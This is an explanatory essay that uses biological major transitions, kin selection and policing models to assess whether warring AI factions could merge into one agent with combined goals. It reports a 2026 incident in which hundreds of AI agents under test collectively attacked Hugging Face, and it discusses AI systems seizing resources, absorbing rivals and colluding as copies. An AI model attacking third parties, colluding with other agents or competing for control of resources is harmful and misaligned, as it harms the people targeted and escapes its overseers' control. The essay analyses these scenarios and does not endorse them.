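# Major evolutionary transitions as an analogy for rival AI systems merging into one agent

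## What a major transition is, and what merging would mean for AI systems

In a major evolutionary transition, units that once reproduced independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger individual with little internal conflict. Animal cells, for example, descend from single-celled organisms that lived and divided alone, and mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy, descend from free-living microbes. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect something comparable of advanced AI systems. They think two systems might settle their differences by building a single agent that pursues a mixture of both their goals. If they are right, a war among several powerful AI systems could end in a merger. Biology looks like useful evidence because there are many cases of separate units becoming parts of one body. How far this evidence applies to AI systems depends on what made those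 cases possible and whether AI systems at war would be in a similar position.

### From a list of events to a definition

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the idea its modern form in 1995, in a book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, and a short article, *The major evolutionary transitions*. They noted in the article that theory gives no reason to expect lineages to grow more complex over time, yet cells with a nucleus are more complex than bacteria, and animals and plants are more complex than single-celled organisms (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1995). They suggested that a series of transitions might explain the increase, each one a change in how living things store and transmit information.

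Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, describes the biological events on the original list. Replicating molecules came together inside compartments. Genes linked up into chromosomes. DNA and protein took over the work that RNA had earlier done alone. Simple cells combined into the eukaryotic cell, the type with a nucleus and mitochondria that makes up animals, plants and fungi. Sex, multicellular bodies and the colonies of ants, bees, wasps and termites followed. The original list also included human language.

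The list mixes different kinds of event. Sex and language changed how information passes between generations, but neither obviously turned free-living organisms into parts of a larger one. Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, leaves both out for this reason and reports that most authors now prefer to define a transition as wholes becoming parts. The book itself supplied the core of that definition when it observed that, in many of these events, entities that had been able to replicate alone could afterwards replicate only within a larger whole.

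It also raised the question the field has worked on ever since: why did natural selection among the parts not wreck the whole? A cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants in the short run, even if this harms the body, as happens in cancer. Such a cell is cheating, which in this literature means taking the benefits of a group's cooperation without contributing one's share.

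In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) built both points into a stricter test. A group has made a major transition only if its members depend on each other so much that they can no longer reproduce outside it, and conflict within it is negligible, so that a biologist can treat the group as a single organism acting towards one end, its own reproduction. They apply the test to a range of species, and some of their verdicts show how demanding it is.

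| Group | Mutual dependence? | Negligible conflict? | Major transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, plants, fungi | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eukaryotic cell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybees, leaf-cutter ants, higher termites | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Social aphids | No | Yes | No |
| *Melipona* bees | Yes | No | No |
| Slime moulds | No | No | No |
| Cooperative vertebrates | No | No | No |
| Human societies | No | No | No |
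| Legumes and their root bacteria | No | No | No |

An animal passes this test because its cells cannot reproduce for long outside the body and all descend from one fertilised egg, which leaves them almost nothing to compete over. The eukaryotic cell also passes, because its mitochondria cannot reproduce without the rest of the cell and reach the next generation only if the cell does.

Slime moulds cooperate but have not made a major transition. Their cells gather into a stalked body that helps them disperse, but only under harsh conditions. They can otherwise live as single cells for many generations, so they do not depend on each other. There is also enough conflict within the group for selection to favour cheats. Among cooperative vertebrates, such as birds whose helpers raise chicks that are not their own, members can still breed if the group breaks up. In many of these species females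 mate with several males, so the young in a nest are less closely related than full siblings. West and colleagues know of no species with that mating pattern that has made a major transition.

For human societies they mark both columns "No" without comment, presumably because people can have children outside any particular society and the interests of people within one differ considerably. In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, however, Szathmáry (2015) dropped sex from his revised list but kept societies with natural language because, he argues, they achieve large-scale cooperation among non-relatives through a negotiated division of labour.

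The disagreement over human societies matters more for AI than any other entry, because people are the closest biological case to rival AI systems. Both are unrelated agents that can talk, bargain and make promises. Human society is a major transition on Szathmáry's list, one reached partly by negotiation, but under the stricter test humans negotiate constantly and have still not fused into anything. The stricter test is better here because the claim about AI is that several agents would become one, and a human society is still many agents, however well it cooperates.

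Two of the failures show why West and colleagues require both conditions, since each group meets only one. Social aphids have little conflict, but the breeding females can manage without their soldiers. *Melipona* bees cannot live apart, but between 5 and 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, far more than the colony can use.

Conflict among the parts can be negligible without being zero. Clarke defines the end point of a transition as a state with no heritable differences in reproductive success among the parts, but acknowledges that real organisms almost never reach it. *The first major transition* (2026) likewise describes selection on the parts as continuing in a suppressed form after the larger unit appears. Conflict can also vary by trait. West and colleagues describe colonies of the ant *Formica exsecta* that behave as one organism when they forage or clear away refuse,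 while queen and workers conflict over the ratio of males to females. Dependence has exceptions too, since some parasites have lost their mitochondria altogether. A merged AI system would therefore not have to be perfectly unified to count as an individual by biological standards. Its internal conflicts would have to be small enough for an observer to ignore them and still predict what it does.

### Relatives and strangers

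Much of the biology depends on relatedness, written *r*, which measures how much more likely than chance two organisms are to share a gene. Any two members of a species have most of their genes in common, so *r* measures only the sharing above that baseline. Two random members of a population have an *r* of about 0, and clones have an *r* of 1. In a diploid species, members carry two copies of each gene. Full siblings in such a species have an *r* of 1/2, because each parent passes on one of its two copies at random and two siblings receive the same copy half the time.

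Relatedness works differently in ants, bees and wasps. Males hatch from unfertilised eggs and carry a single set of genes, so a father passes the same set to every daughter. Sisters with the same father share all of their paternal genes and half of their maternal genes, which makes their relatedness 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A sister and her brother share only the maternal part, or 1/4. Queller uses these figures in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité* to explain why workers in one colony can have different interests from workers in another. If the queen mates with several males, many of the workers are only half-sisters, and their relatedness falls. High relatedness aligns interests because a gene that makes its carrier help a relative can spread through the copies in that relative. Biologists summarise this reasoning as Hamilton's rule.

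Queller also divided major transitions into two types. A fraternal transition joins relatives of the same kind, such as the cells of an animal or the bees of a colony, and their kinship reduces conflict. Because the members are alike, they benefit at first from economies of scale. They specialise later, and some can even give up reproduction entirely because their relatives reproduce on their behalf.

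An egalitarian transition joins unlike, unrelated partners, such as the microbes that formed the eukaryotic cell. The partners gain from the start by combining different abilities. No partner can leave reproduction to the other, because an unrelated partner's offspring do not carry its genes. What prevents conflict is less clear than in the fraternal case. Queller's explanation is mutual dependence, while Szathmáry's is fairness in reproduction, meaning that neither partner can multiply at the other's expense. The two may well occur together, but they suggest different orders of events. If dependence prevents conflict, partners may become peaceful once they can no longer separate. If fairness prevents it, some arrangement must first stop them from exploiting each other.

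### Trade, treaty, alliance, absorption and merger

An AI faction is one AI system, or a group of systems with a common goal, that competes with others for control of resources. Suppose two factions are at war. System A wants the most detailed map of the stars possible and would turn everything it holds into telescopes and computers. System B wants forest to cover as much of the earth as possible. A controls 60 per cent of the data centres, factories and power stations, and B controls the other 40 per cent. Any real conflict would be messier, but this example helps to separate several outcomes that are easy to confuse.

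A and B might trade, with A giving up rainy land that is no use for astronomy in return for computer chips. They might sign a treaty to keep to their own territory and stop attacking each other. They might form an alliance against a third system that threatens both. In each case, A still wants telescopes and B still wants trees. Each keeps its own machines and has a reason to break the arrangement once it would gain by doing so. Many partnerships in nature are like this. Legumes feed the bacteria in their roots and give more to the ones that cooperate better, but the plant can grow without them and the bacteria can still gain by cheating, so the pair fails both of West and colleagues' conditions.

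Absorption is the takeover of one agent's resources or parts by another, whose goals alone survive. A captures B's factories, erases or retrains the software that ran them, and from then on nothing in the world is working for the forests. Merger is the replacement of A and B by one agent, M, that pursues a compromise between their goals. The usual way to make this precise uses utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. If U_A and U_B are the utility functions of the two systems, M maximises

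U_M = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B,

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the goal weight of A. If the weights followed the division of resources, w would be 0.6, though nothing in the definition requires that. At w = 1 the formula describes absorption by A. Seen from outside, a merger and an absorption can end in the same way, with one agent in control of everything. The difference lies in whether B's goal still has any influence on what that agent does, so the mere fact of a single survivor would not show that a merger had taken place.

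This notion of merger goes back at least to *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a short message to a mailing list. Dai started from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things that the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of this but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run an organisation have aims of their own. Dai argued that two AI systems could merge without those losses, because the new agent would want exactly the agreed mixture. A and B would have to check its design only once, while they built it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing rival is running. The advantage of merging depends entirely on that check, which Dai assumed could succeed.

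Dai also described a second route, in which A and B both continue to exist but rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goal. This is closer to the biological pattern, because a mitochondrion remains a working part of the cell, with its own genes. In the first route, A and B disappear when they hand everything to M, and only their goals remain.

Biologists define a major transition by which units can still reproduce by themselves, whereas a merger of AI systems is defined here by whose goals survive. A fusion in the biological sense can therefore amount to absorption in the AI sense. Turney counts as a fusion the hypothesis that DNA replaced RNA as the genetic material after a DNA virus infected a cell with an RNA genome. Over many generations, the viral genome took over the RNA genome's functions until the RNA genome was redundant and vanished.

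M would pass West and colleagues' test for a major transition if no component could leave and become a separate A or B again, and if no component worked for the telescopes at the expense of the share promised to the forests. A merged system containing a remnant still loyal to A and waiting for an opportunity would be like a body with a tumour.

### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting a merger from the biological record can be set out as follows.

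1. Rival replicators, units that copy themselves and compete, have repeatedly become one individual.
2. They did so where their interests coincided, where something suppressed cheating, and where members came to depend on each other.
3. AI factions at war would meet these conditions or have substitutes for them.
4. So their rivalry would end in one merged agent.

This argument is a reconstruction. Its first two steps draw on work by biologists. Writers on AI reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* expects AI systems to merge into unified agents because combining utility functions would make coordination easy, and it doesn't appeal to evolution. Most published work that applies the idea of transitions to AI considers other cases. Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023)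 considers humans joined with AI, and *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, considers populations of AI systems that evolve by natural selection. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes somewhat closer by describing language models, search tools, memory and code interpreters as fusing into composite systems, but those components have complementary functions and were not in conflict with one another.

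The first step describes A and B as rivals, so the many origins of multicellularity are weak evidence about them unless the two turn out to be more alike than they seem. By an estimate that Clarke cites, multicellular life has arisen independently at least 25 times, but according to West and colleagues, it became obligatory only in lineages whose daughter cells stay attached after division. Those cells shared a common descent and were not rivals to begin with. A and B, with different goals and no common descent, would have to follow the egalitarian pattern, as in transitions between species. West and colleagues say that biologists understand these transitions much less well than those within a species, partly because they have happened less often and, in cases like the eukaryotic cell, very long ago.

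The fourth step also claims more than the biology alone supports, because conditions that permit a transition do not guarantee one. Clarke points out that none of the transitions was inevitable and that every kind of unit that joined a larger whole also left descendants that still live alone. Dai's reasoning does point towards a single agent, since any society of AI systems might merge voluntarily to get the most out of cooperation. But Dai also saw that systems that merge by rewriting themselves may need a trusted third party to confirm that everyone has made the agreed change. When only two blocs remain, there is no third party, and A and B would face this problem if they are the last two powers in the war.

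## Shared interests in relatives, symbionts and copies of a model

If A and B already wanted the same things, they could merge without a trusted third party, because neither would gain by cheating. Among organisms, shared interests come mostly from shared genes, and biologists can calculate how much two organisms' interests overlap. The calculation shows why a group can cooperate a great deal and still be far from becoming an individual.

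### The arithmetic of helping

Consider an animal that can either raise its own young or stay at home and help its mother raise more. Let C be the number of its own offspring it gives up by helping, and B the number of extra siblings that survive because it helps. Its relatedness to its own offspring is r_o, and its relatedness to the young it helps is r_h. By Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping when

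r_h × B > r_o × C.

In a diploid species, a helper's relatedness to its own offspring, r_o, is 1/2. If its mother mates with one male for life, all her young are full siblings, so the helper's relatedness to them, r_h, is also 1/2. The two values cancel, and the rule becomes B > C. The helper then does best by doing whatever produces the most young, whether they are its own or its mother's. West and colleagues give r_h = r_o as one way to remove conflict among the helpers in a group.

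If the mother mates with two males who father equal shares of her young, half of the helper's siblings are full siblings, with relatedness 1/2, and the rest are half-siblings, with relatedness 1/4, so the average is 3/8. Selection then favors helping only if B/C exceeds 4/3. A helper that raised five siblings instead of four offspring would add one to the family's total but pass on fewer copies of its genes, since 5 × 3/8 is less than 4 × 1/2.

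| Family | r_h | r_o | Helping pays if B/C exceeds | Conflict among helpers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| One father | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | No |
| Two equal fathers | 3/8 | 1/2 | 4/3 | Yes |
| Very many fathers | close to 1/4 | 1/2 | close to 2 | Yes |

If B/C is 3, helping is favoured in every row, but the conflict in the last two rows remains. A helper in a family with two fathers would still gain by replacing any one sibling in its care with an offspring of its own, because it would exchange a relatedness of 3/8 for one of 1/2. It therefore benefits from laying an egg of its own while helping, or from leaving when a nest site becomes vacant. With a single father, it would gain nothing from the same swap. West and colleagues conclude that a larger benefit from cooperation cannot make up for lower relatedness in a major transition.

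Relatedness also has to be equal across the options the animals actually have. *Melipona* queens mate once, yet many females compete to become queens because the alternative to raising their own young is raising a sister's. Even with a single father, a mother and daughter can differ over whether the daughter should help. The mother is related by 1/2 to her offspring and by 1/4 to her grandchildren, so she gains from a daughter's help whenever B is more than half of C, while the daughter gains only when B is more than C. In a clone every relatedness is 1, so parent and helper also agree.

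### Evidence from bodies, colonies and a fungus

Bodies whose daughter cells stay attached after division are clones, whereas a group that gathers from separate cells, as in slime moulds, may contain several cell lineages. Fisher's 2015 doctoral thesis, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, compared 149 species with clonal groups and 19 whose cells aggregate, a comparison she had published with Cornwallis and West in 2013. Closely related species inherit many traits from a common ancestor, so counting separate evolutionary lineages is more informative than counting species. Nine of the 12 clonal lineages, but none of the five aggregating ones, had become obligately multicellular, which means that they can complete their life cycle only as a body.

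The clonal species also had about six times as many cell types on average and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. Their groups were larger, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Five lineages is a small sample. Cells in aggregating groups can also be closely related, and Fisher cites a relatedness of 0.98 in one case. If relatedness is the cause, even a small departure from clonality matters. Another possible explanation is that cells grown from a single cell are easier to coordinate because they share a developmental history. Fisher accepts that this may affect which arrangements of cells are possible, but argues that it doesn't explain why selection favours them. Her comparison cannot fully separate the effects of relatedness and shared development, because both come from growing out of one cell.

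Insect colonies show a similar pattern. In 2008 biologists mapped the mating habits of 267 species of bees, wasps and ants onto a family tree and inferred how the ancestors of today's colonies had mated. Queens had mated with a single male in all eight independent origins of eusociality, in which workers raise the queen's young. Queens that regularly mate with many males appeared later, and only in lineages whose workers could no longer mate and start their own colonies. This explains how the honeybee can count as a major transition even though its queens mate with many males. By the time multiple mating made workers less related, they could no longer leave and become queens, and they now destroy one another's eggs.

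Critics have asked whether the monogamy finding shows cause and effect. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* points out that if females mated once in most ancestral species in this group, they would have done so in the ancestors of the eusocial species too, whatever caused eusociality. The same method would show that all eight origins of eusociality occurred in species whose males hatch from unfertilised eggs, because the whole group has such males. The biologist E. O. Wilson also objected, in Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, that the comparison left out many lineages that never became eusocial.

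These objections are valid but limited. Cooperative birds and mammals whose females mate with several males provide part of the missing comparison, since none of them seems to have made the transition. The comparison is still incomplete because birds and mammals differ from wasps in many other ways.

Other biologists have built models in which helping evolves without monogamy. In the model from *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, helping could spread even if queens mated two or three times, provided colonies grew fast enough. At the growth rate observed in the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, it spread only if queens mated once. In *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, Boomsma (2025) defended the monogamy hypothesis against a different model, arguing that the model described situations that have not occurred in nature.

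Both models concern how helping begins, which is a question about Hamilton's rule, so they could be right about that without weakening the stricter condition. For example, workers in a fast-growing colony with two fathers would help but still prefer their own young to the average sibling.

Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen varied relatedness directly in an experiment on the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, which grows as a network of filaments (*Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, 2016). Nuclei move freely through parts of the network, so nuclei rather than cells cooperate or cheat. Neighbouring colonies of the same type can also fuse. The researchers kept eight lines of a normal strain, packed so densely that the young colonies all fused, and eight lines of a mutant that could not fuse. In a fused culture, a nucleus could live off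 filaments that others had built. In the mutant lines, each spore grew into a separate colony, and a nucleus that contributed little to growth left fewer spores.

They moved 1 per cent of the spores to fresh tubes twice a week. After 31 transfers, or about 205 generations, spore production in the non-fusing lines had not changed significantly. In the fusing lines it had dropped to about a third of its original level on average, and all eight contained cheats, variants that produced few spores when grown alone. Most cheats beat the ancestral strain when mixed with it, largely by reducing the ancestor's yield.

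The two treatments used different strains, so something other than fusion might have caused the result. To check, Bastiaans and colleagues matched two of the cheats against a strain that could not fuse with them, and the cheats no longer had a significant advantage.

High relatedness did not give perfect protection. Three of the eight non-fusing lines also contained low-yielding variants, which made up 10, 28 and 53 per cent of the spores tested after 41 transfers. These variants may have lived on substances that leaked from their neighbours, though the researchers did not test how well they competed. In the eight fusing lines, cheats replaced the cooperative type in one and coexisted with it in the other seven.

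A similar result came from a slime mould that evolved at low relatedness, in an experiment described in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*. Many clones could no longer form stalked fruiting bodies. Researchers tested a few of these clones against their ancestors, and three quarters could cheat them. Total spore production fell as the share of such clones in the mixture rose.

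The fungus experiment is relevant to AI because starting out nearly identical did not protect the group from cheats. The fusing lines all descended from a single spore, so their nuclei began as near-perfect copies of one another. Mutation then made them differ, and selection inside the shared colony favoured the cheats.

### How unrelated partners come to share an interest

Hamilton's rule gives an organism no reason to help an unrelated partner for the partner's sake, because r_h is zero. The help must also benefit the helper. Vertical transmission, in which a host passes its partner to its own offspring, can ensure this. *Buchnera* bacteria live inside aphids, supply them with essential amino acids and pass only from an aphid to its young. Suppose an aphid with helpful bacteria leaves ten offspring, while an aphid with bacteria that take more from it leaves six. The helpful bacteria then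 spread to ten new hosts and the others to six. Since the bacteria have no other way to spread, they do best by helping the aphid breed.

This works fully only if the bacteria within a host are alike. If two strains share an aphid, the one that multiplies faster can make up more of the next generation, while both strains suffer from having a weaker host. Relatedness therefore still matters in a partnership between species, but among the symbionts (the smaller partners that live in or on the host) rather than between symbiont and host.

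A symbiont that can move between unrelated hosts has less to lose if one host does badly. The bacteria in legume roots spread this way, and Fisher notes that selection can lead them to help less than would be best for the plant. West and colleagues write that, across a range of bacterial lineages, the change from parasite to helpful partner was associated with the loss of this kind of movement.

Even strict vertical transmission leaves some conflict if only one parent passes the symbiont on. In insects, *Wolbachia* bacteria travel from mother to offspring and males can't pass them on, so some have evolved ways to skew the host's offspring towards females. The bacteria and the insect both benefit from more offspring, but they benefit from different sex ratios. West and colleagues add that biologists have no formal theory of exactly what removes conflict between species, so this part is less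 secure than the arithmetic for siblings.

### Copies of one model

Copies of an AI model resemble clones, but they don't necessarily share interests as clones do. Natural selection has shaped clones to act as if they valued their genes wherever those genes are. A model gets its goal from training and instructions, and that goal may or may not extend to other copies. So even if *r* is set at 1 for the many thousands of copies a developer can run, they may not act as one body.

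Two copies of a model can run identical code and still have interests as opposed as those of two strangers, if the code directs each copy to raise its own score. Copy 1 then acts to raise s1, and copy 2 to raise s2. If a block of computing time would add ten points to the score of whichever copy used it, the two would compete for the block. Copy 2's points count for nothing in copy 1's goal, so the equivalent of r_h is 0 while r_o is 1, and no gain to copy 2 would justify even a small loss to copy 1.

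If the code instead directs each copy to increase the area of forest on earth, both copies' goals are best served when the computing time goes wherever it produces the most forest. A hectare counts the same for both, whichever copy produced it, so r_h and r_o are equal. The copies might disagree about facts, such as which valley is best to plant, but they could settle that by sharing evidence. Philosophers call a goal indexical if what it refers to depends on who holds it, as "my score" does and "the area of forest" does not. Only copies whose goals are not indexical share interests the way clones do.

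System B, whose goal is forest, could therefore run as thousands of copies without rivalry among them, provided that training had given it exactly that goal. Training that rewards each run for its own result might instead produce a goal closer to raising that run's own score. Instructions can also set copies against each other, for example when a buyer and a seller each use a copy of the same model to bargain with the other. Conversely, two systems with no code in common would have no reason to conflict if forest were the only goal of both.

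Selfish copies of a model may also cooperate because they reason alike. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. But a copy that knows its partner reasons exactly as it does can expect both of them to make the same choice, so it compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates. Each copy would still prefer to be the lone defector, and would defect if some difference between them made that possible. If only one of them could go on running, the most they could agree on would be a fair lottery to decide which.

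*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested whether language models respond to similarity in this way. It gave models different similarity scores for their partner and observed how they played several cooperation games. Models differed drastically, but some recent ones behaved consistently when the game, the payoffs or the wording of the instructions changed. In a mathematical model based on those models' reasoning, cooperation could be stable when similarity was high enough.

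The experiment also gives two reasons for caution. First, the models cooperated about as much whichever data was used to compute the similarity score. Under the argument from matching choices, the data should matter, because two models may agree on trivia and still act differently when they could gain by defecting. Second, models that read another model's reasoning tended to judge it highly similar to their own. A system that overestimates similarity may cooperate with one that will exploit it.

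Rivals at war would also face the risk that a similarity score was false. In the experiment the researchers supplied the score, but in a war the enemy might supply it. West and colleagues list three ways in which signals stay honest: nobody can fake them, faking them would do the sender more harm than good, or sender and receiver benefit from the same result. Bacteria that coordinate by releasing small molecules are an example of the third, since selection favours this signalling when relatedness is high and works against it when relatedness is low. So an AI system could rely on a rival's claim to be similar only if it could check the claim or already knew that their interests matched.

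Recognising relatives inside a group also did little to bring about the transitions to bodies and colonies. It is useful only where some members are more closely related than others, and such groups usually have too much conflict for a transition. The cells of an animal don't need to check whether their neighbours are related to them. An AI system that must estimate its partner's similarity before deciding whether to cooperate is more like a slime mould cell, which may be next to unrelated cells.

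Copies may also diverge if each keeps learning from its own experience, since small changes could alter what it pursues, as mutation did in the fungus. A developer can limit this by regularly replacing every copy with one common version. The single-celled stage does something similar for an animal, since each new body starts from one set of genes. A faction spread over many data centres might be unable to replace its copies in wartime if the enemy had cut the links between them.

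Natural selection can produce favouritism towards relatives in software. Moreno and Ofria (2021), in *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, let small self-copying programs spread over a grid, gather a resource and control whether their offspring stayed in the family group. Under all four sets of conditions, the programs came to share more of the resource with group members than with unrelated neighbours, even when those members were not their parents or offspring. In two strains, some programs destroyed themselves, causing 2 per cent of deaths in one strain and 15 per cent in the other. However, the experimenters had built in the ability to recognise family members and rewarded tasks that needed coordination. The programs also reproduced and died over many generations. Copies of a language model that a company starts and stops have no comparable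 history, so their similarity gives less reason to expect them to make sacrifices for one another.

Many AI agents may join a common effort without permission, as happened in July 2026 when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in contact with one another took part. This proportion probably understates how willing they were, because the agents were not all running at the same time, and the vast majority of those active on the main afternoon of the attack joined in.

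The figure does not isolate the effect of being copies. OpenAI was running several models in the test, and the agents stood to gain from the same information. Unrelated systems with the same opportunity might have joined in just as readily. Separating these explanations would require comparing groups of copies with mixed groups on the same task, with the same rewards.

### Systems from different developers

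A and B are like an aphid and its bacteria. In the simplest case, A doesn't value forest, B doesn't value star maps, and each helps the other only in return for something.

Real systems might overlap more than that. Developers train on much of the same human writing, so their systems could end up with some aims in common. Suppose A values a factory held by B at three quarters of what it would be worth in A's own hands. The ratio is the same as in the family with two fathers, since 3/8 is three quarters of 1/2. A would hand over a factory if B could do more than 4/3 as much with it. If the two were equally productive, and B discounted A's factories by the same amount, each would rather have the factory itself. Greater gains from cooperation would lead to more transfers, but each side would still care who held the remaining factories.

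A and B could also try to imitate vertical transmission by agreeing that every new data centre will run both systems in fixed proportions. Neither could then expand without the other, and each would lose by sabotaging the other's machines. For bacteria living in an aphid, a shared route to reproduction is nearly enough to align their interests with their host's, because natural selection favours bacteria that leave more descendants. But A wants star maps, and values more copies of itself only as a means to them. The two systems would both want more data centres, but would still disagree about whether to use them for telescopes or for trees.

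## How cheating inside a group is suppressed

If A and B ran side by side in every data centre, each could still gain by taking more than its share of the computing time. Members of biological groups can likewise gain by taking more than their share of food, space or chances to reproduce. Biologists call any arrangement that stops members from gaining at their group's expense repression of competition. Policing is the active form, in which some members spend effort stopping others. Policing matters for A and B because they have no kinship to restrain them.

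### What a group loses without enforcement

Frank (2009), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, uses a simple model to work out how hard the members of a group will compete. The group lives on one resource, such as a pasture. Member j of group i has a level of selfishness z_ij, between 0 and 1, which is the effort it puts into grabbing more for itself. The group's average is z_i. The member's fitness, meaning its reproductive success, is

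w_ij = (z_ij / z_i) × (1 − z_i).

The first factor is the member's share compared with the average share. The second is how much of the resource survives the competition.

Suppose every member of a large group has a selfishness of 0.2, which gives each a fitness of 0.8. If one member moves to 0.3, it takes one and a half times the average share while the shared pasture is barely depleted, so its fitness rises to almost 1.2 and its descendants spread. Once everyone has reached 0.3, everyone's fitness is 0.7, and a member that competes even harder can again do better than the rest.

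Where this stops depends on r. In this model r measures how well a member's own behaviour predicts the average behaviour of its group, with the member itself counted in that average. If the population has settled at a level z* and one member departs from it by x, its group will on average depart by rx. The member's fitness is then

w(x) = (z* + x) / (z* + rx) × (1 − z* − rx).

At a stable level, a small departure in either direction brings no gain. A small increase x raises the first factor by a proportion x(1 − r)/z* and lowers the second by a proportion xr/(1 − z*). The two effects balance when

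(1 − r)/z* = r/(1 − z*),

which gives z* = 1 − r. The part of the resource that survives, 1 − z*, is therefore equal to r.

With r = 1, as in a group of clones, selfishness falls to zero and the whole resource survives. With r = 0.5, selfishness settles at 0.5 and half of the resource is lost. A member that raised its selfishness to 0.6 would take a larger share of a smaller total and end up with 0.49 instead of 0.5. With r = 0.1, selfishness settles at 0.9 and only a tenth of the resource survives.

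Because each member is part of its own group, r never reaches zero. A group of n unrelated members has an r of 1/n, so r is 0.1 for ten strangers and 0.5 for two. Ten full siblings have an r of 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/2, or 0.55. The correlation doesn't have to come from genes. Frank notes that members might choose partners who behave like themselves, or some outside force might make them behave alike.

Frank tested a close variant of the model on fig wasps. Mated females enter a fig, lay their eggs and die, and their offspring mate inside the fig before the daughters leave. Sons compete for mates but produce no young, so a mother who makes extra sons takes a larger share of the matings and leaves fewer daughters for all the sons to mate with. The predicted proportion of sons is (1 − r)/2. In the simplest case r is 1 divided by the number of mothers, so the predicted proportion is a quarter for two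 mothers and two fifths for five. When Frank controlled how many mothers entered each fig, the proportion of sons rose with the number of mothers, as the model predicts.

### When policing pays

In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (Frank, 1995), he added policing to the model. He wanted to explain how the first replicating molecules could form cooperative groups when parasites could take the benefits and contribute nothing. Each member now invests an amount a_ij in policing, at a cost of c per unit, and a_i is the group's average investment. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a version that reduces, if competing has no cost of its own, to

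w_ij = (1 − c × a_ij) × [a_i + (1 − a_i) × z_ij/z_i] × [1 − (1 − a_i) × z_i].

The first factor is what the member has left after contributing to policing. In the second, the group divides a fraction a_i of the resource equally, and members compete only for the remainder. The third is the surviving resource, which is larger than without policing, because policing blocks a fraction a_i of the damage.

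In a group without policing, where selfishness has settled at 1 − r, only a fraction r of the resource survives. If one member then contributes a small amount a of policing, its fitness falls by a proportion ca. The group's average policing rises by ra, which saves ra(1 − r) of the resource, a proportional gain of a(1 − r). Selection favors policing when this gain exceeds the loss, that is, when 1 − r > c, or r < 1 − c.

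| Group | r | Selfishness without policing | Fitness without policing | Policing pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (never) |
| Two unrelated members | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten unrelated members | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Low relatedness therefore makes policing more worthwhile, because unrelated members lose so much without it. If the same r applies to both traits, Frank's formula for the stable level of policing simplifies to 1/c − 1/(1 − r), with a maximum of 1, where c is the fitness a member would give up for full policing. With c at 0.5, ten strangers would settle at about 0.89, and their fitness would rise from 0.1 to about 0.28. For two strangers, the outcome depends heavily on c. With c at 0.4, they would settle at only 0.5, and their fitness would rise only from 0.5 to 0.53. With c at 0.2, they would stop all competition and reach a fitness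 of 0.8.

Policing can also leave members more selfish than before. In the example of ten strangers, selfishness rises from 0.9 to 4.5, although only about a ninth of it has any effect. Frank compares this to the high internal pressure of a deep-sea fish, which explodes when brought to the surface. If competing uses up members' own resources, strong policing can instead make them less selfish, because they would be wasting those resources on efforts that achieve nothing. The members of a peaceful group may therefore have lost their reasons to cheat, or the group may be one that would collapse if enforcement failed.

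Policing burdens only the members who do it but benefits the whole group, so members can also cheat by leaving the work to others. Who does the policing depends partly on strength. Frank (1996) found that small differences between members can have large effects, with the stronger members taking on most of the policing and the weaker ones soon ceasing to contribute.

### Fair meiosis and the single-cell stage

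Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. An animal carries two versions of most chromosomes, one from each parent, and each egg or sperm receives one of the two. Normally both versions have an equal chance of being passed on, so each leaves more copies only if the animal has more offspring.

Some chromosomes break this rule, a phenomenon biologists call meiotic drive. Suppose a driving chromosome gets into nine of an animal's ten offspring but makes those nine 20 per cent less likely to survive. It leaves 7.2 surviving copies on average, while a harmless chromosome with a fair chance of being inherited would leave 5. Including the one offspring without the driving chromosome, 8.2 offspring survive, and each gene on the animal's other chromosomes reaches half of them, or 4.1. If one of those genes restored the fair chance, 9 offspring would survive and the gene would reach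 4.5 of them. Natural selection therefore favours genes that suppress drive, and these can arise almost anywhere else in the genome.

Leigh (1977), in *How does selection reconcile individual advantage with the good of the group?*, compared the genome to "a parliament of genes" that stops small cabals from profiting at the common expense. The comparison works because a driving chromosome is outnumbered. A suppressor can appear on any of the other chromosomes, and all of them gain from it.

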